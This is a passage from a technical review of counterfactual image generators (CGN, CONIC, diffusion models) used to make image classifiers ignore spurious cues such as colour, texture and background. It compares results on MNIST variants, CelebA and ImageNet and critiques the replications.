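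### Choosing the cue by its stability

In an experiment on double-colored MNIST, Sauer and Geiger dropped the assumption that shape is the right cue. They used the CGN's counterfactual images to train three classifiers, one each for shape, digit colour and background colour, and tested all three at the same correlations. The shape classifier's scores were nearly constant.

| Correlation | Shape classifier | Digit colour classifier | Background colour classifier |
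|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85.05% | 58.72% | 82.47% |
| 95% | 85.08% | 62.69% | 87.96% |
| 100% | 85.14% | 65.05% | 90.16% |

Only the shape classifier's accuracy stays the same across the three test sets, so Sauer and Geiger conclude that shape is the causal cue. Choosing the cue by accuracy alone would have wrongly favoured background, because the background classifier is the most accurate of the three at correlations of 95% and 100%, and on average over all three test sets (86.9% against 85.1% for shape).

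The drops are about the size expected if each colour classifier uses only its own cue. Such a classifier should lose about a tenth of its accuracy when a tenth of the digits have the wrong colours. Accuracy for the digit-colour classifier would then fall from 65.1% to 58.5%, close to the measured 58.7%. Accuracy for the background classifier would fall to 81.1%, slightly below the measured 82.5%.

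Like IRM, the test needs labelled images from several environments, but it may not need many images. With 1,000 digits per environment, the difference between two of the background classifier's scores would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the classifier's drop of 7.7 points would be easy to detect. If the correlations were 99% and 100%, the expected drop would be only 0.9 points, and about 9,000 digits per environment would be needed for it to reach two standard errors.

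The procedure replaces only the second of the designer's two choices. Sauer and Geiger still decide that the candidates are shape, digit colour and background colour, and still need a generator that separates them. If the right cue were stroke thickness, none of the three classifiers would isolate it.

A test for stability could also select a spurious cue whose link to the label happens not to vary. If the environments differed only in digit colour and every background matched its digit, the background classifier would score about 90% in all of them, making it as stable as the shape classifier and more accurate. A classifier that guesses at random is stable too, at 10%, so the choice must also depend on accuracy. Sauer and Geiger give no rule for weighing stability against accuracy, and they didn't need one for these three classifiers.

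The right cue can also look unstable. If the handwriting were messier in one environment, the shape classifier would make more errors there. Kamath and colleagues point out that a truly invariant predictor need not have the same loss in every environment. IRM's original condition allows for this, because it requires only that the same classifier be the best one in every environment.

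## Other ways to make the counterfactual images

On colored MNIST, a CGN may be more complex than necessary, because anyone who can color the digits can also recolor them directly. Other generators have improved since 2021. The alternatives differ mainly in whether the designer must know which cue is spurious, have a way to edit it, or have some training images in which the cue and label disagree.

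### Recolouring by hand

On colored MNIST, a short program can recover each pixel's original grey value by comparing the pixel with the digit's full colour. For example, if the full colour of a teal 1 is (0, 128, 128), an edge pixel of (0, 64, 64) has a grey value of 0.5. Repainting the digit in the red (200, 0, 0) changes that pixel to (100, 0, 0). If the program picks a random class colour for every digit, colour no longer predicts the label. The handwriting stays real, so badly generated shapes can't harm the classifier.

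Double-colored MNIST requires one more step, recovering the mask. Each picture has one plain filling colour f and one plain background colour b, and the program can read both from the picture. The only unknown in the blending rule x = m · f + (1 − m) · b is then the mask value m. If f is (0, 128, 128) and b is (120, 20, 20), a pixel of (60, 74, 74) is halfway between them, so m is 0.5. The program can then blend two new colours with the same mask.

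Recolouring works if the designer knows the spurious cue and can change it without damaging the shape. The second condition doesn't hold for Wildlife MNIST, where the filling and the background vary from pixel to pixel. Each pixel gives three equations, one per colour channel, for seven unknowns: the mask value, three values for the filling and three for the background. Solving them requires further assumptions about what digits and textures look like, which the CGN's design and training supply.

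Natural backgrounds are even harder, because cutting a cow out of a meadow requires finding its outline, filling the hole behind it, and dealing with shadows and the green light that the grass reflects onto its belly.

Neither Sauer and Geiger nor Reddy and colleagues report a recolouring baseline for double-colored MNIST. The closest measured results come from Ilse and colleagues, who changed the hues of digits, and Kim and colleagues, who used grey digits. Both methods worked well on digits with a single colour cue. Recolouring would probably beat the CGN's 89.0% on double-colored MNIST, because the training set would then have real digits and the same random colours as the test set.

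### Small random edits

An edit can be useful without replacing the colour completely. Akbar and colleagues tested small random changes to hue, brightness, contrast, saturation and position on two-colour MNIST. They kept the number of training images fixed, so any improvement had to come from the edits rather than extra data. According to their chart, the edits improved test accuracy substantially over ordinary training.

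They write that these edits "do not directly manipulate color", which is hard to accept, since hue and saturation are properties of colour. The colour changes should also matter by their own theory, in which edits reduce confounding only if they disturb spurious features. They prove that, for a linear model, edits that don't change the true outcome never increase the confounding error.

To illustrate the effect, suppose a linear model predicts a label of +1 or −1 from a shape value and a colour value, each also +1 or −1. As in the training data of two-colour MNIST, shape matches the label 75% of the time and colour 85% on average. The table gives the model's weights after training with random noise on the colour value, and its accuracy on noise-free test data where colour matches the label only 10% of the time.

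| Standard deviation of the noise | Weight on shape | Weight on colour | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 10% |
| 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 75% |

Accuracy jumps when the noise exceeds about 0.73, because shape then outweighs colour whenever the two disagree. A real network's accuracy would rise more gradually, since some digits have clearer shapes than others.

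Akbar and colleagues also propose a training loss that prepares the model for the worst edit within a range. In a linear model, this has the same effect as multiplying the variance of the edits by 1 + 1/α, where the designer chooses α. With a noise standard deviation of 0.5 and α = 0.5, the variance triples from 0.25 to 0.75, which is enough to make shape the stronger feature in the example. A version of this method got the best overall result in their comparison on two-colour MNIST.

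They advise using many such edits, in the hope that some change the spurious cue. The theorem doesn't cover edits that damage the shape, which probably explains why Ilse and colleagues lost accuracy when they applied every edit on their list.

### Digits with stroke thickness as an extra cue

Hand editing and the CGN are both harder to use when there is a third cue. *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding* (Reddy, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) adds stroke thickness to colored, double-colored and Wildlife MNIST. In its training sets, the digits 0 to 4 are always thin and the digits 5 to 9 always thick, while the colours or textures match the class 95% of the time instead of always. In the test sets, thickness, colour and texture are all independent of the digit.

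A classifier can use thickness alone to narrow the answer to five digits. The CGN has no separate control for thickness because it is part of the mask. A CGN trained on these digits learns that 3s are thin, so its counterfactual 3s are thin in every colour, but half the 3s in the test set are thick.

This is an example of a general objection by Reddy and colleagues that the CGN's architecture fixes the number and kind of factors in advance. Adding thickness would mean designing another mechanism. Their own method avoids this design work but requires each training image to be labelled with the value of every relevant factor.

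### Pasting patches between images

Reddy and colleagues also tested CutMix on these digits. CutMix normally pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and mixes their labels in proportion to the area each image covers. It gave much lower accuracy than ordinary training on all three datasets, for example 23.1% compared with 43.3% on the double-colored digits.

Reddy and colleagues (2023) explain that CutMix edits only the finished image, so each patch it pastes keeps its pairing of colour and shape.

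That explains why CutMix doesn't help. It probably does harm because it also mixes the labels. If a third of a two-coloured picture comes from a 7, the target is one-third 7, and about a third of the background has the colour of the 7s. Colour therefore predicts the mixed label almost exactly, while the cut has removed part of each digit's outline. Training on such pictures favours colour even more than training on whole digits does.

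AugMix blends several distorted copies of the same image and keeps the digit whole. In the 2022 experiments, it scored within about two points of ordinary training.

### Translating images with a CycleGAN

Reddy and colleagues make counterfactual images by changing one factor of an existing image, so they don't have to model all the factors. They use a CycleGAN, a pair of generators that translate between two groups of images. For a dataset in which most red digits are 7s, the procedure is:

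1. Put the red 7s in one group and all other red digits in the other.
2. Train a generator to turn a red digit of another class, such as a 9, into a red 7.
3. Apply the generator to digits that are neither red nor 7s, so that a blue 1 becomes a blue 7.

Step 2 doesn't need matching pairs of images. A discriminator classifies whether the output looks like a real red 7, and the second generator translates the output back. The cycle loss is the difference between the original image and the image after both translations. It makes the first generator less likely to produce a 7 unrelated to its input.

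The cycle loss doesn't constrain which properties change. In CONIC, Reddy and colleagues therefore add two pretrained networks that compare each image before and after translation. One penalises the generator if the digit's features stay similar, and the other penalises it if the colour's features change.

The procedure needs some red digits that are not 7s. In a training set of 50,000 digits where 95% have the colour of their class, each colour has about 250 digits whose class doesn't match and 4,750 whose class does. Sauer and Geiger's original datasets have no mismatched digits, so the training in step 2 could not begin. Like IRM, but unlike the CGN, CONIC needs these bias-conflicting images.

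Thickness is an exception. The training set has no thin 7s, but the generator can learn to turn thick 9s into thick 7s. Given a thin 1, it might then produce a thin 7, if it preserves the stroke width on a kind of input it wasn't trained on.

### CONIC's results

Reddy and colleagues added 10,000 counterfactual images to the training set for the colored digits and 15,000 to each of the other two. They also tested the methods on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity face photographs, where the classifiers had to identify hair colour. The table gives test accuracy for classifiers trained with each method.

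| Method | Colored, with thickness | Double-colored, with thickness | Wildlife, with thickness | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 46.4% | 43.3% | 28.3% | 70.6% |
| Conditional GAN | 41.9% | 30.7% | 17.5% | 71.0% |
| Conditional VAE | 49.6% | 42.0% | 34.2% | 71.5% |
| Conditional β-VAE | 51.2% | 51.6% | 33.9% | 74.3% |
| AugMix | 47.4% | 44.9% | 26.3% | 71.9% |
| CutMix | 20.4% | 23.1% | 12.1% | 73.7% |
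| IRM | 55.3% | 49.7% | 50.3% | 72.3% |
| CGN | 42.2% | 47.5% | 43.8% | 69.3% |
| CONIC | 65.6% | 92.4% | 77.7% | 79.6% |

CONIC has the highest score in every column, and on the digits the margins are far larger than the variation between runs. It also produced the images faster, taking one to three minutes per factor, compared with 103 to 111 minutes for the CGN.

The CGN scored very low, and on the colored digits it did worse than ordinary training, the reverse of what Sauer and Geiger found. Thickness must account for some of this, and Reddy and colleagues observe that the CGN fails to capture the shape of very thin digits. Both replications also had trouble training a CGN on ordinary colored MNIST, so the generator may simply have failed.

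The number of images may matter too. Reddy and colleagues write that they used only 1,000 counterfactual images for the CGN scores in their table, and that using more lowered its accuracy further. They say this when discussing faces, so it may not apply to the digits. If it does, the comparison is badly unequal, because Sauer and Geiger found little benefit from fewer than 10,000 images.

CONIC's own scores are also puzzling, because it got 92.4% on the double-colored digits but only 65.6% on the colored ones, which have one fewer spurious cue. The extra 5,000 images are unlikely to explain the 27-point gap, and the paper gives no other reason.

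The result on faces is weaker than it looks. About 4% of the men in CelebA are blond, so a classifier can learn to treat a male face as evidence against blond hair. CONIC turned photographs of dark-haired men into photographs of blond men, and Reddy and colleagues added 10,000 of these to the training set. But their test set contains only blond men, so a classifier that answered "blond" every time would score 100%. Training on thousands more blond faces makes the classifier answer "blond" more often, whatever it learns about gender. A fair test would also include dark-haired men, blond women and dark-haired women.

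On the face images, removing the two comparison networks lowered accuracy from 79.6% to 73.7%, so most of the gain over ordinary training came from those networks rather than from the plain CycleGAN.

### Diffusion models

By their 2023 paper, Reddy and colleagues had moved to a diffusion model, a type of generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step. For training, a program mixes a real image y₀ with random noise ε:

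yₜ = √ᾱₜ · y₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

The number ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step t increases, so later steps contain more noise. A network predicts ε from yₜ and t, and the loss is the squared error of this prediction.

For example, with ᾱₜ = 0.25, a pixel of 0.8 and noise of −0.4 give 0.5 · 0.8 − 0.87 · 0.4, or about 0.05. A network that correctly predicts the noise can undo the mixing and recover 0.8. To generate an image, the program starts with pure noise and removes a little of it at each step, using the network's predictions. In a conditional diffusion model, the network also receives properties such as the digit's class, so the user can choose what to generate.

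Reddy and colleagues used such a model to vary only the digit's shape, because in their theory randomising that one factor is enough. They tested this method on digits with the same three cues as before.

| Method | Colored, with thickness | Double-colored, with thickness | Wildlife, with thickness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.8% | 50.1% | 41.8% |
| Only digits with independent colours | 64.9% | 48.9% | 44.0% |
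| The same digits, repeated and added | 75.4% | 57.4% | 45.5% |
| AugMix | 73.0% | 54.1% | 36.6% |
| CutMix | 43.7% | 32.0% | 16.6% |
| CycleGAN | 68.8% | 46.3% | 34.7% |
| Conditional GAN | 61.3% | 41.0% | 17.5% |
| Conditional VAE | 69.3% | 51.6% | 31.9% |
| Diffusion model | 80.3% | 73.8% | 62.7% |

The diffusion model raised accuracy over ordinary training by 11 points on the colored digits, 24 on the double-colored ones and 21 on the Wildlife ones. Repeating the few digits whose colours are independent of the class until they were as numerous as the original training set (third row) added four to seven points without a generator.

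A plain CycleGAN did worse than ordinary training on all three datasets. The table in the 2023 paper doesn't include CONIC, so it doesn't directly compare the team's two methods.

The two papers' results can't be combined either. Ordinary training on the colored digits scored 46.4% in the 2022 paper and 69.8% in the 2023 paper, so something in the set-up must have changed. But the digit scores for the CGN and IRM are identical in both papers, including the margins of error, so Reddy and colleagues probably copied them from the earlier paper. The table above leaves them out for that reason.

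The conditional generators learned only from the independently coloured digits. This prevented them from learning the link between colour and class, but it left very little training data, about 2,500 images if the full set has 50,000. Thickness still matches the class in this subset, because every training digit from 0 to 4 is thin. The diffusion model therefore had no thick 3 to learn from, which may be one reason why its best score is only 80.3%.

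On faces, the benefit depended on how many unbiased photographs were available. In one experiment, most men in the training set were not smiling and most women were, and the test set largely reversed this. A classifier trained in the ordinary way recognised smiles with 80.9% accuracy, and adding images from the diffusion model raised its accuracy to 87.4%. But training on a balanced subset of the real photographs did better, at 88.5%. Even the rarest group, smiling men, had 3,000 photographs, which seems to have been enough to make generated ones unnecessary.

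For hair colour, the diffusion images did help more than the balanced subset, with 94.7% against 83.0%. Ordinary training already reached 91.2%.

### Editing one attribute of a real image

A conditional diffusion model can generate an image of a new man with blond hair, but a counterfactual in Pearl's sense must show the original man with different hair. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (Rasal, Kori and colleagues, 2025) describes how to do this with all three of Pearl's steps, including abduction, which Sauer and Geiger skip.

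They first run the generator backwards, using a version of the diffusion process in which the same starting noise always gives the same image, so each step can be approximately reversed. Given the photograph and its true attributes, this recovers noise from which the model would generate that photograph. They then change one attribute, such as hair colour, and run the generator forwards from that noise.

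The noise records where light and dark areas lie, but it doesn't reliably preserve a person's identity. Rasal and colleagues therefore train a second network to summarise the photograph in a short code, which they keep fixed during the edit. They call this step semantic abduction.

One can check the quality of an edit without knowing what the true counterfactual looks like. The procedure should return the original image if no attribute is changed, or if an attribute is changed and then changed back. A separate classifier can confirm that the edited image has the requested attribute.

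### Correlations inside the generator

The quality of an edit depends on how well the generator can produce the new combination of features, but ordinary generators copy the correlations in their training data. In the 2022 experiments, for example, the conditional GAN's images kept the link between digit and colour, and adding them to the training data lowered accuracy on all three digit datasets, by up to 13 points.

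Sakurai and Yamanishi (2026), in *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction*, trace the problem to the training loss, which averages over the training data. When 95% of the digits have the colour of their class, each matching pair of class and colour makes up 9.5% of the data, but each of the 90 other pairs makes up only about 0.06%, so large errors on a rare pair hardly affect the average.

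The usual correction is to weight each example by

w = P(label) / P(label | attribute)

A matching digit then gets a weight of 0.1/0.95, or about 0.11, and a mismatched one gets 0.1/0.0056, or about 18. With these weights, every pair counts equally. Existing methods of this kind train a new diffusion model from scratch, which is expensive. Sakurai and Yamanishi instead fine-tune a finished model, and replace the true noise ε as the training target with

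base prediction + η · w · (ε − base prediction)

where η is a step size. With η = 1, a weight of 1 gives the ordinary target. Smaller weights keep the new prediction near the old one, and larger ones push it beyond the true noise. They prove that a network which fits this target has a lower error on the balanced distribution as long as η · w stays below 2, and they therefore cap the weights at 1.9.

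On digits, this cap would seriously limit the method. A network that fitted the target perfectly would keep a fraction (1 − ηw)² of the base model's avoidable squared error. That fraction is 0.81 for a capped weight of 1.9 and 0.80 for a weight of 0.11, so the method would remove only about a fifth of the avoidable error on both rare and common pairs. These figures follow from the formula, and fine-tuning may do better in practice if it stops before the network fully fits the target.

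Sakurai and Yamanishi tested the method on artificial data points, tables and numerical summaries of texts, not on images. They measured the distance between generated and true points for rare combinations, where lower is better:

| Method | Clusters | Spiral |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.73 | 4.79 |
| Stronger guidance by the conditions | 1.56 | 4.08 |
| Weighted training from scratch | 0.70 | 3.77 |
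| Fine-tuning with the new target | 0.72 | 3.66 |

On the spiral, fine-tuning matched weighted training from scratch with 40 additional passes through the data, while the other methods took 100 to 200. On the clusters, neither made much difference. Guidance (second row), a common way to make a diffusion model follow its conditions more closely, doubled the error on the clusters because it pulled the results towards common combinations. This is a risk for anyone who makes counterfactual images with a standard generator.

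They also used generated examples to correct classifiers. The task was to predict from law students' records who passed the bar exam. For each student the first classifier misclassified, they generated four new examples with the original label and four with the opposite one, keeping attributes such as race unchanged. Accuracy for non-white students rose from 75.5% to 77.7%, while overall accuracy fell from 91.1% to 90.7%. Duplicating the misclassified students instead gave the same 77.7%. This lowered overall accuracy slightly more, but did more to reduce the difference in false positives between white and non-white students. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

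All these weights require every combination of label and attribute to occur at least occasionally. In Sauer and Geiger's colored MNIST, most pairs of digit and colour never occur, so there are no images of those pairs to give more weight to.

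## The same method on photographs

Photographs are a harder test for the CGN than digits. Sauer and Geiger trained a single generator for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. It can produce an image of a mushroom with a barrel's texture in front of a grey whale.

Choosing the shape, texture and background separately from 1,000 classes gives a billion combinations, so a classifier can train on only a small fraction of them.

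### Pretrained networks in the generator

The adversarial loss that worked on digits did not scale to ImageNet. Sauer and Geiger therefore start each mechanism from the weights of BigGAN, an existing GAN that generates pictures of all ImageNet classes. An unmodified copy of BigGAN turns random noise and class labels into target pictures. The CGN itself trains on these pictures and never on real photographs. For each target, the three mechanisms receive the same noise and label as BigGAN, and a reconstruction loss measures how much their blended result differs from BigGAN's picture. One part of this loss compares the pixels, and the other, a perceptual loss, compares features that another pretrained network computes from the two pictures.

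Each mechanism starts out able to draw a whole picture, so it needs an additional loss that makes it specialise.

Sauer and Geiger get the mask from U2-Net, a network that others had trained on 10,553 pictures to mark the most conspicuous object. U2-Net marks objects regardless of class, so in a picture of an elephant it may also mark parts of a tree. Training corrects this by changing the picture U2-Net receives. The shape mechanism learns to exaggerate the features of the relevant object, which makes it stand out more.

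A texture loss replaces the shuffling used on the digits. It takes 36 patches of 15 by 15 pixels from the places where the mask is closest to 1, arranges them in a six-by-six grid, and enlarges the grid to the full picture size of 256 by 256 pixels. The texture mechanism is trained to produce output that resembles this grid, again by the perceptual measure. During training, the object's texture gradually replaces the background in that output.

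The background mechanism uses U2-Net in the opposite way. Its loss falls as U2-Net detects less of an object in the image, so the object shrinks and disappears, and the mechanism fills the gap with scenery. Sauer and Geiger attribute the success of this loss mainly to BigGAN, which can already generate realistic surroundings and only has to unlearn the object.

The version for photographs depends on more outside information than the one for digits. Its generator gets help finding objects from U2-Net, which was trained on pictures in which people had marked the object.

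Starting from pretrained networks also saves computing time. Sauer and Geiger report that training took 12 hours on one ordinary graphics card. Bagad and colleagues estimated that it would take more than 200 hours with the default settings in the published code, then found a second configuration file that brought the time down to about 20 hours. Ankit and colleagues estimated 167 hours and used the published generator instead of training their own.

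The images vary in quality. Some are better than BigGAN's, which occasionally give an elephant eight legs. The shape mechanism seems to learn a general outline for each class and leaves out the extra legs. But Bagad and colleagues call the counterfactual images "highly unrealistic", although the shape, texture and background are easy to recognise. They found that the generator does poorly on intricate textures, such as a crossword puzzle, and on crowded scenes, such as a sweet shop. For classes such as cliff dwellings, Ankit and colleagues found images with no visible object.

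### Removing one loss at a time

Sauer and Geiger tested whether the generator needs all its losses by switching them off one at a time and retraining it. Their first measure, the inception score, is high if a pretrained classifier labels each generated picture confidently and the labels vary across the set. BigGAN scores 202.9, which serves as an upper limit because the CGN imitates BigGAN's pictures. Their second measure, the average mask value, is close to 0 or 1 if a single mechanism draws almost the whole picture.

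Bagad and colleagues repeated the test.

| Loss removed | Inception score, original | Average mask, original | Inception score, replication | Average mask, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 130.2 | 0.3 | 156.1 | 0.3 |
| Shape | 85.9 | 0.2 | 100.8 | 0.3 |
| Texture | 198.4 | 0.9 | 186.5 | 0.4 |
| Background | 195.6 | 0.1 | 200.9 | 0.1 |
| Reconstruction | 38.4 | 0.3 | 19.3 | 0.4 |

The generators with the highest scores failed to control shape, texture and background separately. Without the texture loss, the texture mechanism can keep producing BigGAN's complete picture, and a mask close to 1 everywhere passes that picture on almost unchanged, so the result looks realistic. The same happens with the background mechanism when its loss is missing. Without the shape loss, the masks become partly transparent or cover only part of the object, so texture and background mix. Without the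 reconstruction loss, nothing requires the finished picture to look realistic.

Bagad and colleagues found the same in their replication, except when the texture loss was missing. The average mask value was then 0.4, which does not indicate a collapse. But in the pictures, they saw that the texture mechanism's output still contained some background. The texture loss therefore does seem necessary, although the numbers did not show it. Bagad and colleagues conclude that these two measures may not be enough to support the original claim.

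The inception score is also unreliable because it depends on how many pictures are scored. Sauer and Geiger do not say how many they used. Bagad and colleagues chose 2,000 because it produced scores like the original ones, so that choice partly explains why the two sets of scores are similar in size. Ankit and colleagues found that the published generator's score levelled off at 198 as they added pictures, far above the original 130.2. It is therefore uncertain how much realism the CGN loses compared with BigGAN.

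Neither paper reports training classifiers on pictures from the altered generators. The test shows that the losses affect the pictures, but not how much each loss helps a classifier ignore texture or background.

### A classifier with three heads

On the digits, the classifier only had to predict the class that supplied the shape. For photographs, Sauer and Geiger wanted to keep high accuracy on ordinary pictures, where texture and background are often useful. They replaced the last layer of a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, already trained on ImageNet, with three parallel layers, called heads, that share the rest of the network. On a counterfactual image, one head has to predict the class of the shape, another the class of the texture, and the third the class of the background.

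On a real photograph, the classifier averages the three heads' scores for each class, and the loss depends only on that average. Half of the 512 images in each training step are real and half are counterfactual. A smaller share of counterfactual images gave worse results, and a larger share lengthened training without improving them.

A made-up example shows how the average works. The picture shows a cat with elephant skin on a savannah, and the numbers are the heads' scores for two of the classes.

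| | Cat | Elephant |
|---|---|---|
| Shape head | 5 | 1 |
| Texture head | 0 | 6 |
| Background head | 1 | 3 |
| Average | 2.0 | 3.3 |

The shape head classifies the shape correctly, but the classifier as a whole outputs "elephant". Separate heads let us see the prediction from each cue, but their average still depends on all three cues. The average is therefore not an invariant classifier, even if every head is perfectly invariant to the other two cues.

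Training on real photographs may also keep the heads from becoming fully invariant. An error in the average of the three heads' outputs leads to the same correction for each head, so the shape head also learns from photographs in which texture reveals the class, and it can reduce its loss on them by using texture.

### Shape bias

Sauer and Geiger measured the heads' preferences with a test that Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its cue-conflict images combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that the test has 1,280 images in 16 broad classes, made from 160 pictures for the shapes and 48 for the textures. The pictures are combined by style transfer, which repaints one picture so that its local patterns resemble those of another.

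Shape bias is the number of images for which the network's prediction matches the shape, divided by the number for which it matches either the shape or the texture. If the prediction matches the shape for 100 images, the texture for 300 and neither for 880, the shape bias is 100 / (100 + 300), or 25%.

The comparison includes networks trained on stylised ImageNet, in which style transfer makes the photographs look like paintings. Local texture is then of little use for predicting the class.

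| Training images and output tested | Shape bias | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 21.4% | 76.1% | 92.9% |
| Stylised ImageNet | 81.4% | 60.2% | 82.6% |
| ImageNet and stylised ImageNet | 34.7% | 74.6% | 90.0% |
| ImageNet and CGN, shape head | 54.8% | not reported | not reported |
| ImageNet and CGN, texture head | 16.7% | not reported | not reported |
| ImageNet and CGN, background head | 22.9% | not reported | not reported |
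| ImageNet and CGN, average of the heads | not reported | 74.0% | 91.7% |

Top-1 accuracy is the share of ordinary test photographs for which the network ranks the correct class first. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which it ranks the correct class among the first five.

As intended, the shape head classifies by shape far more often than an ordinary network does, and the texture head less often. This is good evidence that the counterfactual images can steer what a head learns, even on photographs. But the shape head still classifies by texture in 45% of the cases that count, whereas on double-colored MNIST the colours made practically no difference to the shape classifier's accuracy.

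Sauer and Geiger report the 74.0% accuracy for the average of the three heads, but they give no shape bias for that average and no accuracy for the shape head alone. Their table therefore doesn't show that a single classifier has both a shape bias of 54.8% and an accuracy of 74.0%. The mean of the three heads' shape biases is 31.5%, slightly below the 34.7% for a classifier trained on ordinary and stylised images together. The averaged classifier's shape bias could be higher or lower than that mean, because heads with more confident predictions have more influence on the average.

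In their replication, Bagad and colleagues examined this informally with Grad-CAM heatmaps of a few pictures. On counterfactual images, texture often determined the averaged prediction. For one picture labelled as a water bottle, both the texture head's prediction and the averaged prediction were "banana". These few examples come from a classifier trained on little data, but they are consistent with the concern that averaging undoes much of the shape head's reliance on shape.

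Stylised training has an advantage in this test because style transfer also produced the test images. The CGN's images look quite different, so its shape head is tested on an unfamiliar kind of picture. Training on stylised images alone gives by far the highest shape bias, but top-1 accuracy falls by 16 points. Adding them to ordinary photographs lowers accuracy by only 1.5 points, compared with 2.1 for the CGN.

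It is unclear why the CGN lowers accuracy. Sauer and Geiger say that their generated images are not good enough to improve a classifier on ImageNet, and that even the best generators of the time did not produce images that were. Part of the loss might therefore come from training on generated images, regardless of how they combine shape and texture. They report no control like the one on digits, where they added images from an ordinary GAN, although BigGAN's images would have been convenient for this.

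### The background gap

The second test measures how much a classifier relies on the background. Sauer and Geiger use the background gap, a measure Xiao and colleagues proposed in 2020. It is based on ImageNet-9, a subset of ImageNet sorted into nine broad classes. One version of the test images puts each object on a background from its own class, and another puts it on a random background. The gap is the difference in accuracy between the two versions. A classifier that ignores the background should have a gap of zero.

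| Training images | Original pictures | Matching backgrounds | Random backgrounds | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 95.6% | 86.2% | 78.9% | 7.3 |
| Stylised ImageNet | 89.2% | 73.1% | 63.7% | 9.4 |
| ImageNet and stylised ImageNet | 94.7% | 85.9% | 78.5% | 7.4 |
| Pictures with random backgrounds | 73.3% | 71.5% | 71.3% | 0.2 |
| ImageNet and CGN | 94.2% | 83.4% | 80.1% | 3.3 |

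Adding CGN images reduces the gap from 7.3 to 3.3 points, while stylised images leave it unchanged or increase it. This supports one of the main arguments for the method, that the designer can choose which cue to randomise. Stylisation changes a picture's texture but doesn't put the object in a new setting.

However, of the 4.0 points by which the gap shrank, 2.8 come from lower accuracy on matching backgrounds and only 1.2 from higher accuracy on random ones. A classifier that no longer uses the background should lose some accuracy on matching backgrounds, because it can't benefit when the background is helpful. But someone who needs a classifier for unfamiliar surroundings gains only the 1.2 points, which is roughly 50 more correct answers on about 4,000 test pictures. Sauer and Geiger don't report how much the results vary between training runs.

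The gap is also a poor measure on its own, because a classifier that guesses has a gap of zero. The network trained directly on pictures with random backgrounds has a gap close to zero, but it is less accurate than the CGN classifier on all three sets of test pictures, possibly because it had fewer images to train on.

Sauer and Geiger attribute the remaining 3.3 points partly to differences between generated and real pictures. A simpler reason may be that a head trained to recognise backgrounds contributes a third of each answer, if these scores come from the averaged classifier, as seems likely. Testing the shape head alone would show how much of the gap remains without the background head.

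### Two replications on a small part of ImageNet

Both replication teams lacked the computing power for the full dataset, which has more than a million training photographs, so they used ImageNet-mini, which has the same 1,000 classes but only 34,745 training photographs, or about 35 per class. Both teams generated their counterfactual images with the published CGN and started their classifiers from a pretrained ResNet-50.

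Bagad and colleagues found the same pattern in the heads. The shape head had a shape bias of 49.1%, compared with 20.5% for the texture head and 25.7% for the background head. The averaged classifier had a top-1 accuracy of 56.2%, almost 18 percentage points below the original.

The classifier's background gap was 4.9 points, also smaller than the ordinary network's 7.3 in the original paper. But the gap was smaller only because accuracy fell more on matching backgrounds (by 13.0 points) than on random ones (by 10.6). Bagad and colleagues regard the result as support for the original claim. It does support the claim that the gap shrinks, but it doesn't show a practical benefit.

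They then tested the averaged classifier on three sets of difficult pictures: ImageNet-A, which contains unaltered photographs that ordinary classifiers tend to get wrong; ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings; and stylised ImageNet.

| Test pictures | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Averaged CGN classifier | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-mini | 75.6% | 56.8% | 75% |
| ImageNet-A | 3.4% | 1.4% | 41% |
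| ImageNet-Sketch | 24.1% | 11.8% | 49% |
| Stylised ImageNet | 19.2% | 17.2% | 89% |

The CGN classifier did worse on all of them, but the comparison is unfair. The ordinary network was trained only on the full ImageNet, while the CGN classifier was trained further on 35 photographs per class and on unrealistic generated images, which could have undone much of its earlier training. A fair baseline would be the same ResNet-50 after the same further training on ImageNet-mini alone.

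The last column divides the CGN classifier's accuracy by the ordinary network's, to allow for the general loss. On stylised pictures, the CGN classifier kept 89% of the ordinary network's accuracy, compared with 75% on normal photographs, as one would expect if it relies less on texture. On drawings it kept only 49%, although they have little texture or colour and should be comparatively easy for a classifier that uses shape. There is no sign in these results that the method helps with pictures other than those made to test texture and background, though they don't refute it.

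Ankit and colleagues found no gain in shape bias. Their shape and background heads both scored 47.0% and their texture head scored 37.0%, compared with 48.1% for the ordinary network. Only the texture head changed in the intended direction. But their ordinary network has more than twice the shape bias that Sauer and Geiger report for the same architecture, so the two teams probably calculated shape bias differently or used different weights.

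Their classifier got 90.3% right in training but only 11.4% in testing, compared with 73.1% in testing for the ordinary network. They blame the low realism of the counterfactual images. The classifier labelled one photograph of an iPod as an American chameleon, apparently using the object and ignoring the background.

This result suggests a fault in the training or the evaluation. Unrealistic images and the small dataset cannot fully explain it, because Bagad and colleagues used the same published generator and dataset, and their classifier reached a much higher 56%. The background test also suggests a fault. The ordinary network of Ankit and colleagues scored 17.3% on the original pictures of ImageNet-9, whereas a similar network scored 95.6% in the original ImageNet-9 paper. With altered backgrounds, Ankit's network scored 6.4% and 7.7%, less than the 11% expected from guessing among nine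 classes. A network that can tell 1,000 classes apart with 73% accuracy should not fail at nine broad ones. Ankit and colleagues themselves consider the scores too low to support any conclusion.

The small training set therefore limits the two replications differently. It probably accounts for much of the accuracy lost in Bagad and colleagues' replication. Their results still show that the heads can specialise, but not how much the method would help or hurt with a million photographs. Ankit and colleagues' results are hard to use even as a rough check. Trained classifiers from the original experiments would have helped both teams, but neither had access to any.

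### Whether ordinary networks rely on texture

One reason to train on counterfactual photographs is the belief that ImageNet classifiers rely more on texture than on shape. Recent work disputes both this belief and the test used to support it.

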